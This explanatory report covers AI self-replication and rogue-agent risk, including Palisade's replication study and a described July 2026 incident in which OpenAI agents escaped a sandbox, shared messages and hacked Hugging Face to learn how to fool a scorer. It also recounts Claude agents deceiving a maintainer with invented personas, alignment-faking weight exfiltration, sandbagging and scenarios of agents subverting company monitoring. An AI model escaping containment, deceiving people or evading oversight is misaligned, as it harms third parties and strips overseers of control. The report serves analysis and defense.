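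## Whether the danger is rogue AI or people using AI

A worm spreads only if a person releases it or an AI system starts it unasked. In Palisade's study, people told the models to replicate. Live Science reported that the models "did not spontaneously decide to reproduce themselves" and presented criminals with AI agents as the bigger concern. The observation is correct, but it does little to show that criminals are the bigger concern, because the experiment could not have revealed whether a model would replicate without being told to.

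### What obeying an order can show

If researchers tell every agent in a test to replicate, an agent with a strong tendency to copy itself will behave the same way as an agent with none. To measure that tendency, they have to give an agent the means to replicate without telling it to and see what happens, and Palisade did not run such a test.

The refusals come closest to evidence about propensity, but they are hard to interpret. Air and colleagues recorded the larger Qwen model refusing in 77 of 124 runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second, and 327 of 421 against the third. The researchers also varied how they described the task, so the target may not explain the differences. Either way, the refusal rate changed greatly with the situation. And a model that refuses to break into a computer for a stranger may still do it to finish a task it has accepted.

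Palisade's result matters to both of the threats in the paper. A person who releases a worm already has a motive, so the model needs only the ability to replicate. Air and colleagues think state-aligned groups and criminals would want such a tool for evading sanctions, collecting intelligence, or keeping access to a network while its owners try to remove them. An AI acting on its own would need both the ability to replicate and a reason to do it. A model that can't replicate is safe in this respect whatever its inclinations, but Palisade's result weakens the case for assuming that models can't.

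How much the rise in success rates adds to the danger of rogue AI depends on whether models had been held back by ability or by motive. In 2025, AISI's *RepliBench* post suggested that AI systems might be kept from escaping human oversight in the wild mainly by limited capabilities rather than by a lack of motivation. It cited experiments in which models had tried to disable oversight or copy out their own weights. In the Palisade study, Air and colleagues concede that current systems may lack lasting motives to replicate. The rise in success rates removes the main obstacle if AISI was right in 2025, but a large one remains if current systems do lack such motives.

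### The case for putting criminals first

Jeff Watkins told Live Science that the realistic near-term concern was attackers using AI agents "to accelerate familiar attack chains". He did not expect a leading model to roam the internet like a digital organism, and he thought a model as powerful as Claude Mythos currently needed too much computing power to replicate. Criminals already have motives, targets and working methods, so they can benefit from a faster tool immediately.

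Most of the harm Watkins describes would not require self-replication. A criminal can rent a GPU for a dollar or two an hour and run a hacking agent on it without copying the model anywhere. Self-replication would give the criminal free computing power and let the operation survive the loss of any one machine. Watkins's argument is mainly about AI hacking, so it would hold even if Palisade's agents had failed every time they tried to copy themselves.

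Five months later, Varun Chandrasekaran, who teaches electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, reached a similar view about Anthropic's study of household devices. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report, he called human attackers using AI the biggest current threat and said such attacks were already happening "at scale". He ranked human attackers first despite a prominent counterexample three months earlier, when agents running on OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face.

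Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, also expects AI to help attackers do familiar things more cheaply, and told Bonifacic that it would "change the economics between attackers and defenders". But he thinks self-replicating models are coming, and he left open what form they would take and what damage they would do.

Watkins and Chandrasekaran were both ranking present dangers. Such a ranking is a sensible basis for deciding what a company should defend against this year, but it is less useful for judging a danger that has yet to occur, because a new kind of incident will rank below crime until it happens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in September that AI could take over the internet with a lasting botnet within a year or sooner. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,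 was more careful in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). She considered it reasonable to think about AI spreading by itself, given that summer's incidents, but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

### Why long tasks might produce a motive

Palisade's argument that rogue AI is a danger rests on how companies train their models. Developers want agents that can work alone for longer, and Air and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of tasks that agents can complete was doubling about every four months. An agent does better on a long task if it has more resources and avoids being shut down, so training that rewards success on such tasks could unintentionally reward self-preservation too.

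The two works they cite for this step, from 2008 and 2022, are theoretical predictions. It is uncertain whether training would lead an agent to resist shutdown or take extra resources. Training can only strengthen habits that affect the score, and if nobody tries to shut an agent down during training, resisting shutdown can't raise its score. Developers can also penalise agents that take more resources than they need. But an agent might learn a general habit of getting past obstacles and later apply it to a shutdown.

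Experiments show that models can act this way in particular situations. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. This is strong evidence that a situation can trigger the behaviour, but much weaker evidence of a lasting drive, since the behaviour almost vanished in the control condition.

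However, a lasting drive may not be necessary. In Palisade's run across four countries, every new copy started from the original prompt and so had the same goal. An agent that replicated once to finish a task could pass that task on in the same way. The goal would then persist in a text file, whether or not training had put anything like it into the weights.

### A test in which nobody asked for copies

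Live Science and Palisade probably drew their opposite messages from the same September 2025 study, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It tested 21 models, counting three of them twice because they ran with and without extended reasoning. The team's lab, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had already set out the main idea in an earlier report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The instructions never ask for replication, so the agent has to decide on it by itself.

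Each agent ran as a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by software that starts and stops copies of programs as demand changes. In one scenario, requests were piling up and the agent had to reduce its load to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service to free resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Each model had ten trials per scenario.

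In both scenarios, 18 of the 21 models made at least one copy. But a human administrator would normally add copies to an overloaded service too, so Zhang and colleagues also counted the trials in which an agent made more copies than the task needed. Fourteen models did this at least once under heavy load, and 11 did so when the process was removing copies. Across all models, it happened in about a third of trials in each scenario.

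| Model | Heavy load: trials with a copy | Heavy load: trials with too many | Copies being removed: trials with a copy | Copies being removed: trials with too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking of Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B reversed between the scenarios. A single score for each model's tendency to replicate would hide this, and a reassuring result in one situation does not guarantee the same in another.

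The researchers also repeated the heavy-load task with four models, this time forbidding the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. Any copying was therefore disobedient, so this test is the paper's most direct evidence about unwanted replication. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 2 of 10 trials, down from 9, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether. Qwen3-32B still made copies in 9. According to the paper's text, the Claude models all complied, but its results show that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all 10 trials, though never more than the task needed.

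The researchers then added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed. With the threat, o4-mini made copies in 3 of 10 trials, up from 2, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a worrying sign of self-preservation. One extra trial could easily be chance, and none of the other three models copied itself more often under the threat.

Copying was also far easier than in Palisade's study. The agents had permission to administer the cluster, and a single command was often enough to start more copies. For the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, a copy contained only the agent software and still relied on the developer's servers. When an agent "escaped" the process that was removing copies, it set up a new group of copies on the same cluster, where an administrator could delete them. The researchers had defined this as the correct solution to the task, so some of the behavior that looks like a survival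 instinct is the agents doing the task well.

### Whether both citations are fair

Palisade wrote in its summary that over half of the tested models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. The summary is close to the wording of the paper's abstract and includes the important condition that the models had access to a cluster. But "attempted" is the wrong word, because far more than half of the models made copies. The figure of over half fits those that made too many. The summary also omits that copying was an ordinary way to do the job.

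As Live Science reported, Zhang and colleagues argue that the ability to replicate is not dangerous in itself. Their results support this, since models that copied themselves equally often differed widely in how often they made too many copies. But they made the point to argue for testing what agents do under pressure, and they call the risk a "pressing reality". Live Science left this out and used the point to reassure readers about a capability test.

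Both citations are broadly accurate, but what they leave out could mislead readers. The study shows that many models from 2024 and 2025 copied themselves too freely when copying helped with an assigned task. None of its trials tested whether a model with no such task would replicate, or whether one would break into another computer to do so.

### No spontaneous attempts, and what that is worth

The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, made the broader claim that no models in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The institute's own claim covered only self-replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

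The institute and Zhang's Shanghai team set different tasks, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. The institute asked models to carry out steps such as buying computing power from a cloud provider, which gives an agent little reason to copy itself. The Shanghai team gave its agents a problem that copying would solve.

The institute gives few details of how it looked for spontaneous replication. For sandbagging, it ran an automated check on more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about doing badly on purpose. A search of that size can still miss rare behaviour, because something a model does once in 100,000 runs has less than a 3 percent chance of appearing in 2,700, but would happen about ten times in a million. The institute also noticed that a few models recognised they were being tested and acted differently, so good behaviour in a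 laboratory may not carry over to ordinary use.

More worrying evidence came in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took harmful action that nobody had asked for against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused.

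AISI does not describe any self-replication, and no agent tried to break out of its test environment. But in May, Jeffrey Ladish speculated that a future AI might find machines to run on by tampering with software that many developers use, among other methods. By July a model had tried such tampering unprompted, though for another purpose.

AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence in completing the assigned task and does not suggest that the agent wanted to survive. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though it also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The institute ran the tests with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off, and it could not tell whether the agent knew its targets were real. The runs were also not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one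 had left behind. The rate of 10 in 122 is therefore a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

The AI Security Institute reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The findings summarised on the institute's blog by the end of October included no case of a model replicating unasked. These results support Palisade's concession about lasting motives but make it less comforting, because an agent that will deceive strangers to finish an exercise might also copy itself if that looked like the way to finish.

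These cases are also hard to classify as the work of either criminals or rogue AI. The people running the exercise had a legitimate purpose, and the agent was pursuing the goal they had set. But it acted against their wishes, so it was a rogue AI in the ordinary sense, even though it had no ambition of its own.

### A worm its maker cannot recall

A criminal's worm could also become a rogue AI after its release. If someone released a worm like Palisade's, which depends on no outside server, and later wanted to stop it, the copies would keep following their original instructions, even if the model had no survival instinct.

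The worm's maker could include a channel for sending it new orders, as the operators of hijacked networks usually do. But defenders can look for that channel and seize or block it. A criminal who wants the worm to survive therefore has a reason to leave the channel out, even though that means giving up control. Some criminals would accept that, and others would lose control through a programming mistake.

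Older malware could keep running after its makers lost interest, but it could not improve without them. Bailey told Bonifacic that Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices, ran on many kinds of hardware, but people had to adapt it to each new kind. An AI worm might do that work itself and so keep finding new machines after its maker had gone. Mirai also shows that criminals can badly misjudge the effects of what they build. In 2016, its operators attacked Sony's PlayStation Network and also hit Dyn, a company that looks up internet addresses, cutting many users off from Amazon, PayPal and Twitter.

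Criminals will probably be able to start such a worm before an AI could do so alone. They can choose a small open-weight model, remove its refusals, write tools for the steps it gets wrong and rent the first machine. A leading model acting by itself would first have to steal its own weights or find a substitute. This supports Watkins's view that people using AI are the nearer danger, but it also means the first AI system nobody can shut down might be one that a criminal released.

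Palisade's results suggest that a worm built from the models it tested would usually fail to spread. In most of its runs, the researchers' own software launched each new attacker. When the agents had to launch it themselves, the larger Qwen model produced a working copy in only 2 of 32 runs, and a smaller one in 1 of 16.

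## Whether it has happened outside the laboratory

The Guardian's May headline included the quotation "No one has done this in the wild". Two months later, agents running on OpenAI models left an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a public library of AI models. By October, a former US National Cyber Director thought recent "breakout events" had settled whether AI worms were plausible. But Palisade mainly tested whether a model could be copied, and an agent can break into a real company without copying one.

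### What would count as a case

In a full case of self-replication outside the laboratory, an AI agent would break into a computer without the owner's consent and start a working copy of itself there, and that copy would do the same to another computer. If the first copy didn't spread to another computer, the agent would still have replicated itself in the wild, but it would not be a worm. The case would count even if a criminal had ordered it, since Palisade's agents were also following orders.

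Several kinds of attack resemble self-replication but do not copy the model. Malware can send questions to a remote AI service and act on the answers. The malware may spread widely, but the model's weights stay on the service's computers, and the company that runs the service can close the account. Hidden instructions can also spread between AI applications. NDTV gives the example of email assistants that read a malicious instruction and pass it on to other agents. Only the instruction is copied, since each assistant already has a model to run on.

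*Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, describes a case that is harder to classify. It concerns agents built with OpenClaw, an agent harness, whose character and instructions fit in text files of about 50 kilobytes. These files are more than two million times smaller than the Qwen model Palisade's agents installed, so O'Reilly's objection about noisy transfers would not apply. But such an agent still needs a model from elsewhere, and the supplier can cut off its access. An agent that stole access keys from many customers would be harder to stop, though it still would not have copied a model.

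### How the agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through a package service on OpenAI's network. Agents that were stuck found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to reach the internet.

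They also used the service to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They estimate that 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

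On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

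In its first disclosure, OpenAI reported that the agents were seeking the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the answers. The agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

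### Whether they copied any weights

None of these accounts reports that an agent copied a model's weights. The agents put a small control program on Hugging Face's servers, and every five seconds the program collected new commands from a public dataset. The model that wrote the commands stayed on OpenAI's computers. The attack therefore worked like malware that depends on a remote AI service, except that the AI was directing the attack. The phrase "self-migrating command-and-control" in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to the channel for sending commands, not to a model moving itself.

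There is better evidence about Hugging Face's systems than about OpenAI's. Hugging Face investigated its own servers and found no sign of tampering with its public models. Its interests differed from OpenAI's, and it had no reason to hide a model running on its machines. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July and reached tokens for the service that stores its cloud passwords. This matters more for weight theft, because Jeffrey Ladish's scenario requires a leading model to take its weights from its developer's servers.

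OpenAI describes the access the agents gained there and mentions no stolen weights. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not examine this stage, and their remit did not cover the extent of the break-in at any stage. The public therefore has an independent account of how the agents behaved, but not of everything they could have taken from OpenAI.

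### What the attack showed about switching agents off

The agents were easy to stop because they depended on OpenAI's computers. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of them stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. This was probably not a response to the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI did not connect its models with it until 20 July. Activity fell sharply after 12 July, partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use of the research model. Neither shutdown would have affected a worm that carried its own model weights.

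Ladish had said in May that a company could still switch off a misbehaving model in its data centre. He was right, but the company has to know that it has a reason to. On 27 June, a security alert had led OpenAI's staff to agents that were scanning its network and using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took more than a week after the break-in to realise that it had a reason to switch the model off.

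Some of the agents' work also remained after they were stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found code and key material from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. On 9 July, before the attack began, one agent had passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent later directed hundreds of others. Once the attack picked up on 11 July, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it. A goal and the knowledge needed to pursue it had spread from agent to agent, although no model had copied itself.

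Anthropic later tested a simpler form of this. Kumari reports in *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks* that agents given notes by earlier agents got a model running on unfamiliar hardware in at least 61 percent of attempts, compared with 45 percent for the first generation. A worm that carried a model and its predecessors' notes could therefore improve as it spread.

The attack is also relevant to O'Reilly's comment, quoted in Futurism, that Palisade's result might look "far less scary" in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Hugging Face had AI-assisted monitoring and shut the agents out about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, much faster than Mandiant's median of 10 days. But the agents had already gained administrator access, and Palisade's agents needed an hour or less for each copy. O'Reilly was talking about much weaker agents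 working in small numbers, so the attack does not prove him wrong, but it does show that ordinary monitoring may be too slow for stronger agents.

### Other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the Claude models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to break out of it.

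The AI Security Institute's July exercise, in which agents took harmful action against real people and organisations, did not involve self-replication either. The table compares the two companies' incidents with the main laboratory tests.

| Case | Broke into real machines without consent | Got a model running on a captured machine | Copies spread further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, May 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
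| Toronto worm, June 2026 | No | Yes, in a separate test | Yes, though most replicas used a shared model |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Claude models in Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Yes | None reported | None reported |

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had therefore met each part of the definition, but not all of them in one real attack. Jaydeep Singh, Kaspersky's general manager for India, told Kumari in October that "we have not yet seen a fully autonomous AI worm spreading across real networks". His statement is useful evidence because Kaspersky sells security software and sees a lot of malware. In Bonifacic's feature at the end of that month, Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech worm researcher, also described self-replicating models as a future development.

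A real case of self-replication might not be obvious at first. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it, or whether that model was open-weight or a company's hosted service. It learned the answer because OpenAI had its own records, but a criminal would not supply any. To confirm a case, investigators would need to find the weights and a running inference server on a hacked machine, along with evidence that an agent had put them there, since someone who had installed the model by hand could leave much the same files.

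A small outbreak could also end before anyone examined it closely. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it reviewed old transcripts. Because a large, fast AI worm would be hard to miss, the lack of a confirmed case is good evidence that there hasn't been one. It is weaker evidence that no agent has ever copied a model onto a single hacked machine.

### The argument returns in October

On 12 October, Zhou and Freeman published Anthropic's tests on cheap household devices, the first detailed account of how the "persistent botnet" Dario Amodei had warned of in September might arise. The objections that followed were much like those made in May.

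Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026). He said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, which competes with Anthropic, had made nearly the same joke about cheap TVs the day before, in a post that Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) reprinted. Martin may have been echoing him, so the two remarks may not be independent.

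Martin's charge fits Amodei's warning better than it fits the research. ETV Bharat reports that Zhou and Freeman compared the worm they had in mind to a slowly multiplying swarm of fruit flies. Anthropic itself estimates that two million hacked devices would have the computing power of about 40 H100s, which is a long way from taking over the internet. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the tests did not show replication through commercial data centres, where a worm would find much more computing power.

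Four days before the report, Anthropic announced a programme to bring its Claude models and engineers to companies that run power grids and water systems. This commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the slow speeds Anthropic published weaken the case for alarm.

Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He accepted that Anthropic had worked under controlled conditions but was concerned about a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices. He said there might be "no single place to shut it down" if it ran on many devices without a central service. Palisade made a similar argument in May. Jessica Ji of Georgetown was less sure, saying the likelihood was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

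Security specialists disagreed widely in a longer article that Formosa Deportiva reposted. Joshua Saxe, who led development of Meta's AI security effort, worried that his colleagues were not taking such risks seriously enough. Ariel Herbert-Voss, an early security expert at OpenAI who now runs a security start-up, said existing defenses were not ready for worms that learn as they go. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a vice-president at the security firm SentinelOne, dismissed the work as "nifty stunt hacking" and said nothing about it was truly feasible or impactful.

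The article made Anthropic's result sound stronger than it was. It described one malicious program that spread through smart televisions and split itself among 15 of them. But the TV boxes and the spreading were part of separate experiments, and the agent spread only across emulated devices. If the experts were reacting to the article's description, some of them were judging a combined experiment that did not take place.

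Guerrero-Saade is right that Anthropic's slow worm would have had little impact, but his claim that "nothing" was feasible goes too far, since Palisade's Qwen agents had already broken into machines and copied themselves. He also complained that such research feeds the idea that models have "a mind and will of their own". Nobody has to believe that to recognise that the July agents caused serious trouble. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fitted the July case if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended rather than a model developing malicious goals of its own.

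### Inglis and the "breakout events"

Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director under President Biden, made the strongest statement. In the article Formosa Deportiva reposted, he said that "several breakout events over the past six months" had settled whether AI worms are plausible. He thought the better question was how people would use them, counter them or combine them with other technologies.

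Inglis did not name the events. If he meant the July incidents, they show that AI agents can break out of a test and into a real company, but they do not show replication. The evidence for replication comes from Palisade and Toronto, whose agents never left machines that the researchers controlled. Together, this evidence makes an AI worm plausible, so his conclusion is reasonable. But a reader could easily take "breakout events" to mean that AI worms had already escaped.

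### Whether anyone changed their mind

None of the four outside experts from May (O'Reilly, Woźniak, Watkins and Casanova-Mazet) is quoted here on Anthropic's report, so the quotes don't show whether any of them has changed his view. The range of opinion in the press widened, though. All four had been fairly calm in May, but in October people with long careers in security were arguing in public about whether their own profession was complacent.

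Some of this difference may come from which people the reporters called, but the reasons people gave had also changed. Ji and Inglis both pointed to what had happened over the summer, and ETV Bharat's report traced the debate about rogue AI to the attack on Hugging Face. That attack added no evidence about models copying themselves, but it made people more willing to believe that an AI agent might do something drastic without being asked, which Palisade's study could not show.

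Jonas Guan, who co-wrote the Toronto study, said the capabilities were developing very rapidly, but that an AI worm should not top anyone's list of AI fears. He said Anthropic's version moves very slowly, and worms behave in predictable ways that defenders can detect and block. His own worm spread faster, on a network with few defenses. Gadi Evron, who was organizing a conference on AI security, took nearly the opposite view. He agreed that much of what AI companies say is marketing but thought the reality "dwarfs any PR".

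### When people expect it

The forecasts made after July give dates close together, but they are about different things.

| Forecaster | When | What would become possible | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | August 2026 | Agents hiding a lasting operation inside an AI company | About February 2027 |
| Amodei | September 2026 | AI hijacking the internet with a persistent botnet | By September 2027 or sooner |
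| Zhou and Freeman | October 2026 | Small models replicating on their own | End of 2026 |
| Canal | October 2026 | Self-replicating AI | Summer 2027 |

Chris Canal's forecast appeared in Bonifacic's feature. Zhou and Freeman called their date a rough projection, which assumes that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer keep improving at their past rate. Such dates could be too late, because progress can be faster than a past trend suggests, as Claude's sudden jump on Palisade's test shows. They could also be too early, because a small model might learn every step and still fail too often to keep a worm going. Zhou and Freeman were also unsure what form a replicator would take. According to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, they considered both a "digital slime mold" and stronger models that could hack into data centres.

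Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had a different worry. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer models into the operation. The agents would not need to move any weights or find any GPUs, because the company would already be running them on its own hardware. The company could still shut them down but might not know it needed to.

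That would not be a worm, and the Guardian's headline would still be true. Most of the obstacles that O'Reilly and Woźniak described would not apply, since both were thinking about an AI moving between companies' networks. Zhou and Freeman's date, the end of December 2026, comes first. If small models do reach that level, the headline will still be true until somebody releases one or an agent starts spreading without being asked.

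## What commentators said defenders and governments should do

If the forecasts made since July are roughly right, companies and governments have only months to prepare for AI worms. The commentators quoted in May offered little advice specific to such worms. Watkins's and O'Reilly's comments suggest measures that security teams already recommend. Ladish thinks ordinary security will eventually fail, and he wants governments to track the most powerful chips.

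### Ordinary security

Jeff Watkins told Live Science that self-replication was probably less urgent for now than the familiar problems of ransomware, stolen login details, attacks through software suppliers, and ordinary exploitation of software flaws. A company with a limited budget would deal with those first.

Three of the four problems on Watkins's list are also ways for an AI worm to spread, so their ranking matters less in practice than it seems to. Palisade's agents exploited software flaws and stole login details, and Ladish expects a rogue AI to reach machines with GPUs by tampering with software that developers use. A company that addressed the problems on the list would also block much of a worm's route. Ransomware is a partial exception, because backups help a company recover from it but don't stop a copied model from running unnoticed on the company's GPUs.

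In remarks that Futurism quotes, Jamieson O'Reilly thought the agents would struggle in a monitored company. That makes monitoring the main protection. Besides large transfers and unusual GPU use, Air and colleagues list new inference servers and network scanning as signs that defenders could look for. Scanning may be the most useful sign, because it happens before the break-in and a real worm would have to do far more of it than Palisade's agents did.

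These measures work against criminals and rogue agents alike because they block a step in the attack, whatever the motive behind it.

| Measure | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Installing updates promptly | Closes flaws that attackers can read about | Unknown flaws, and devices whose makers issue no updates |
| Separating parts of a network | Keeps an agent on one machine from reaching the rest | Stolen login details that work in several parts |
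| Limiting large transfers | Stops or slows the copying of weights | Small models, and companies that move models every day |
| Watching GPU use | Can reveal a copy that is already running | Owners who don't know what normal use looks like |
| Checking the identity of cloud customers | Makes it harder to rent GPUs under a false name | Agents that hijack a real customer's account |

Other defenses work only against people. Police can arrest a criminal, and governments can freeze a gang's money or threaten the state that shelters it. None of that would deter a rogue agent with no owner, so defenders would have to rely more on technical measures.

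Ladish also told The Cognitive Revolution that individuals should leave automatic updates on for their operating system and browser, and install critical security fixes right away. The advice is less simple for code libraries, which programmers use to build software, because attackers have recently slipped malicious code into some of them. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, mentioned developers who wait until a release is seven days old so that others can find any tampering first. Ladish thought keeping libraries up to date mattered most for software exposed to the internet. Waiting a week is risky for such software because the Toronto worm could use flaws that had only just become public.

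He also passed on a rule from the programmer Simon Willison for people who run AI agents. An agent is at risk if it can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages out, because a stranger can hide an instruction in that material telling the agent to send them the data. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, but it would not necessarily stop worms that spread as hidden instructions, because an agent with no private data could still read such an instruction and pass it on. Ladish said he had not spent much time on agent security and that others on his team knew more.

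Most of this advice works poorly in homes. Patching needs a manufacturer that issues updates and an owner who installs them, and many cheap household devices have neither. Nobody watches the network, and Labenz admitted that he might not notice a rogue process on his own Mac mini. An owner can put a TV box on a separate guest network, which would help protect the household's computers but wouldn't stop the box from attacking other homes. Manufacturers and internet providers could do more. The Android devices that Anthropic emulated had a debugging connection open without a password. A manufacturer could turn that connection off before selling a device.

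### Inside AI companies

Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that a rogue model would probably try to compromise an AI company, because AI companies have most of the computing power. It might take over the company's monitoring and show researchers records that looked fine.

At a recent conference on self-improving AI, Labenz had heard staff from several companies discuss their safety plans. He estimated that they may have expected most of their safety to come from reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. A company can rely on this only on computers it controls, and only if the records are genuine. A sensible first step would therefore be to keep the monitoring on systems the agents cannot reach. The July attack supports this, since OpenAI's agents broke into part of the company's own research network.

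### Tracking chips and limiting self-improvement

Ladish's main proposal is that the United States and China should know where each other's advanced chips are and roughly what those chips are used for. The two countries could then agree not to hand AI development over to AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, until researchers understand those systems' motives much better. He thinks reaching that understanding could take five or ten years. He does not object to using AI for medicine or ordinary products in the meantime.

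The two futures Ladish described in the same interview connect a limit on self-improvement to the experiment with four vulnerable web applications. The agreement is meant to keep progress gradual, so that the ordinary measures have a chance of working.

Palisade's study gives this proposal only limited support. It shows that a copied model can keep running without its developer, which is a good reason to care where the chips are. It provides no evidence about how fast AI could improve itself, so that part of the argument must rest on other research.

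Chip monitoring would also miss some of what Palisade tested. Ladish was talking about data centres, but a compressed version of the smaller Qwen model fits on a gaming graphics card, and no government is likely to track those. An agreement could not recall the open-weight models people have already downloaded. Its main effect would be to limit how powerful the next generation of rogue systems could become.

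Ladish considers the monitoring technically feasible but thinks politics is the biggest difficulty. Labenz offered him several alternatives, including a protocol that would trace every AI agent's actions to a known person or company, so that others could refuse to deal with agents that couldn't be traced. Ladish welcomed more exploration in general but did not pick any of Labenz's alternatives. Such a protocol would make it harder for a rogue agent to rent a server, but not to break into one.

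### Whether company policies still cover replication

Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both given self-replication a smaller place in their safety policies. They don't openly criticise this, but it contrasts clearly with the rising success rates in their study. Their account of both policies is accurate but leaves out the companies' reasons.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets four thresholds, none of which concerns replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research. This was Anthropic's second update to the policy in the two months after Palisade's study, following one on 26 May, and the change notes for neither update list a change on replication.

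The notes do explain why Anthropic first demoted replication, in October 2024. Anthropic wrote that it had originally made replication a trigger because it wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. It made replication a "checkpoint" instead, which would prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards.

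A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, found the change unsettling and complained that Anthropic had not explained it. The change notes do give a reason, but it is a conclusion stated without evidence. It also covers only the early levels of ability Anthropic first had in mind. Models have since become much better at replication, so the reason may need another look even if it was sound in 2024.

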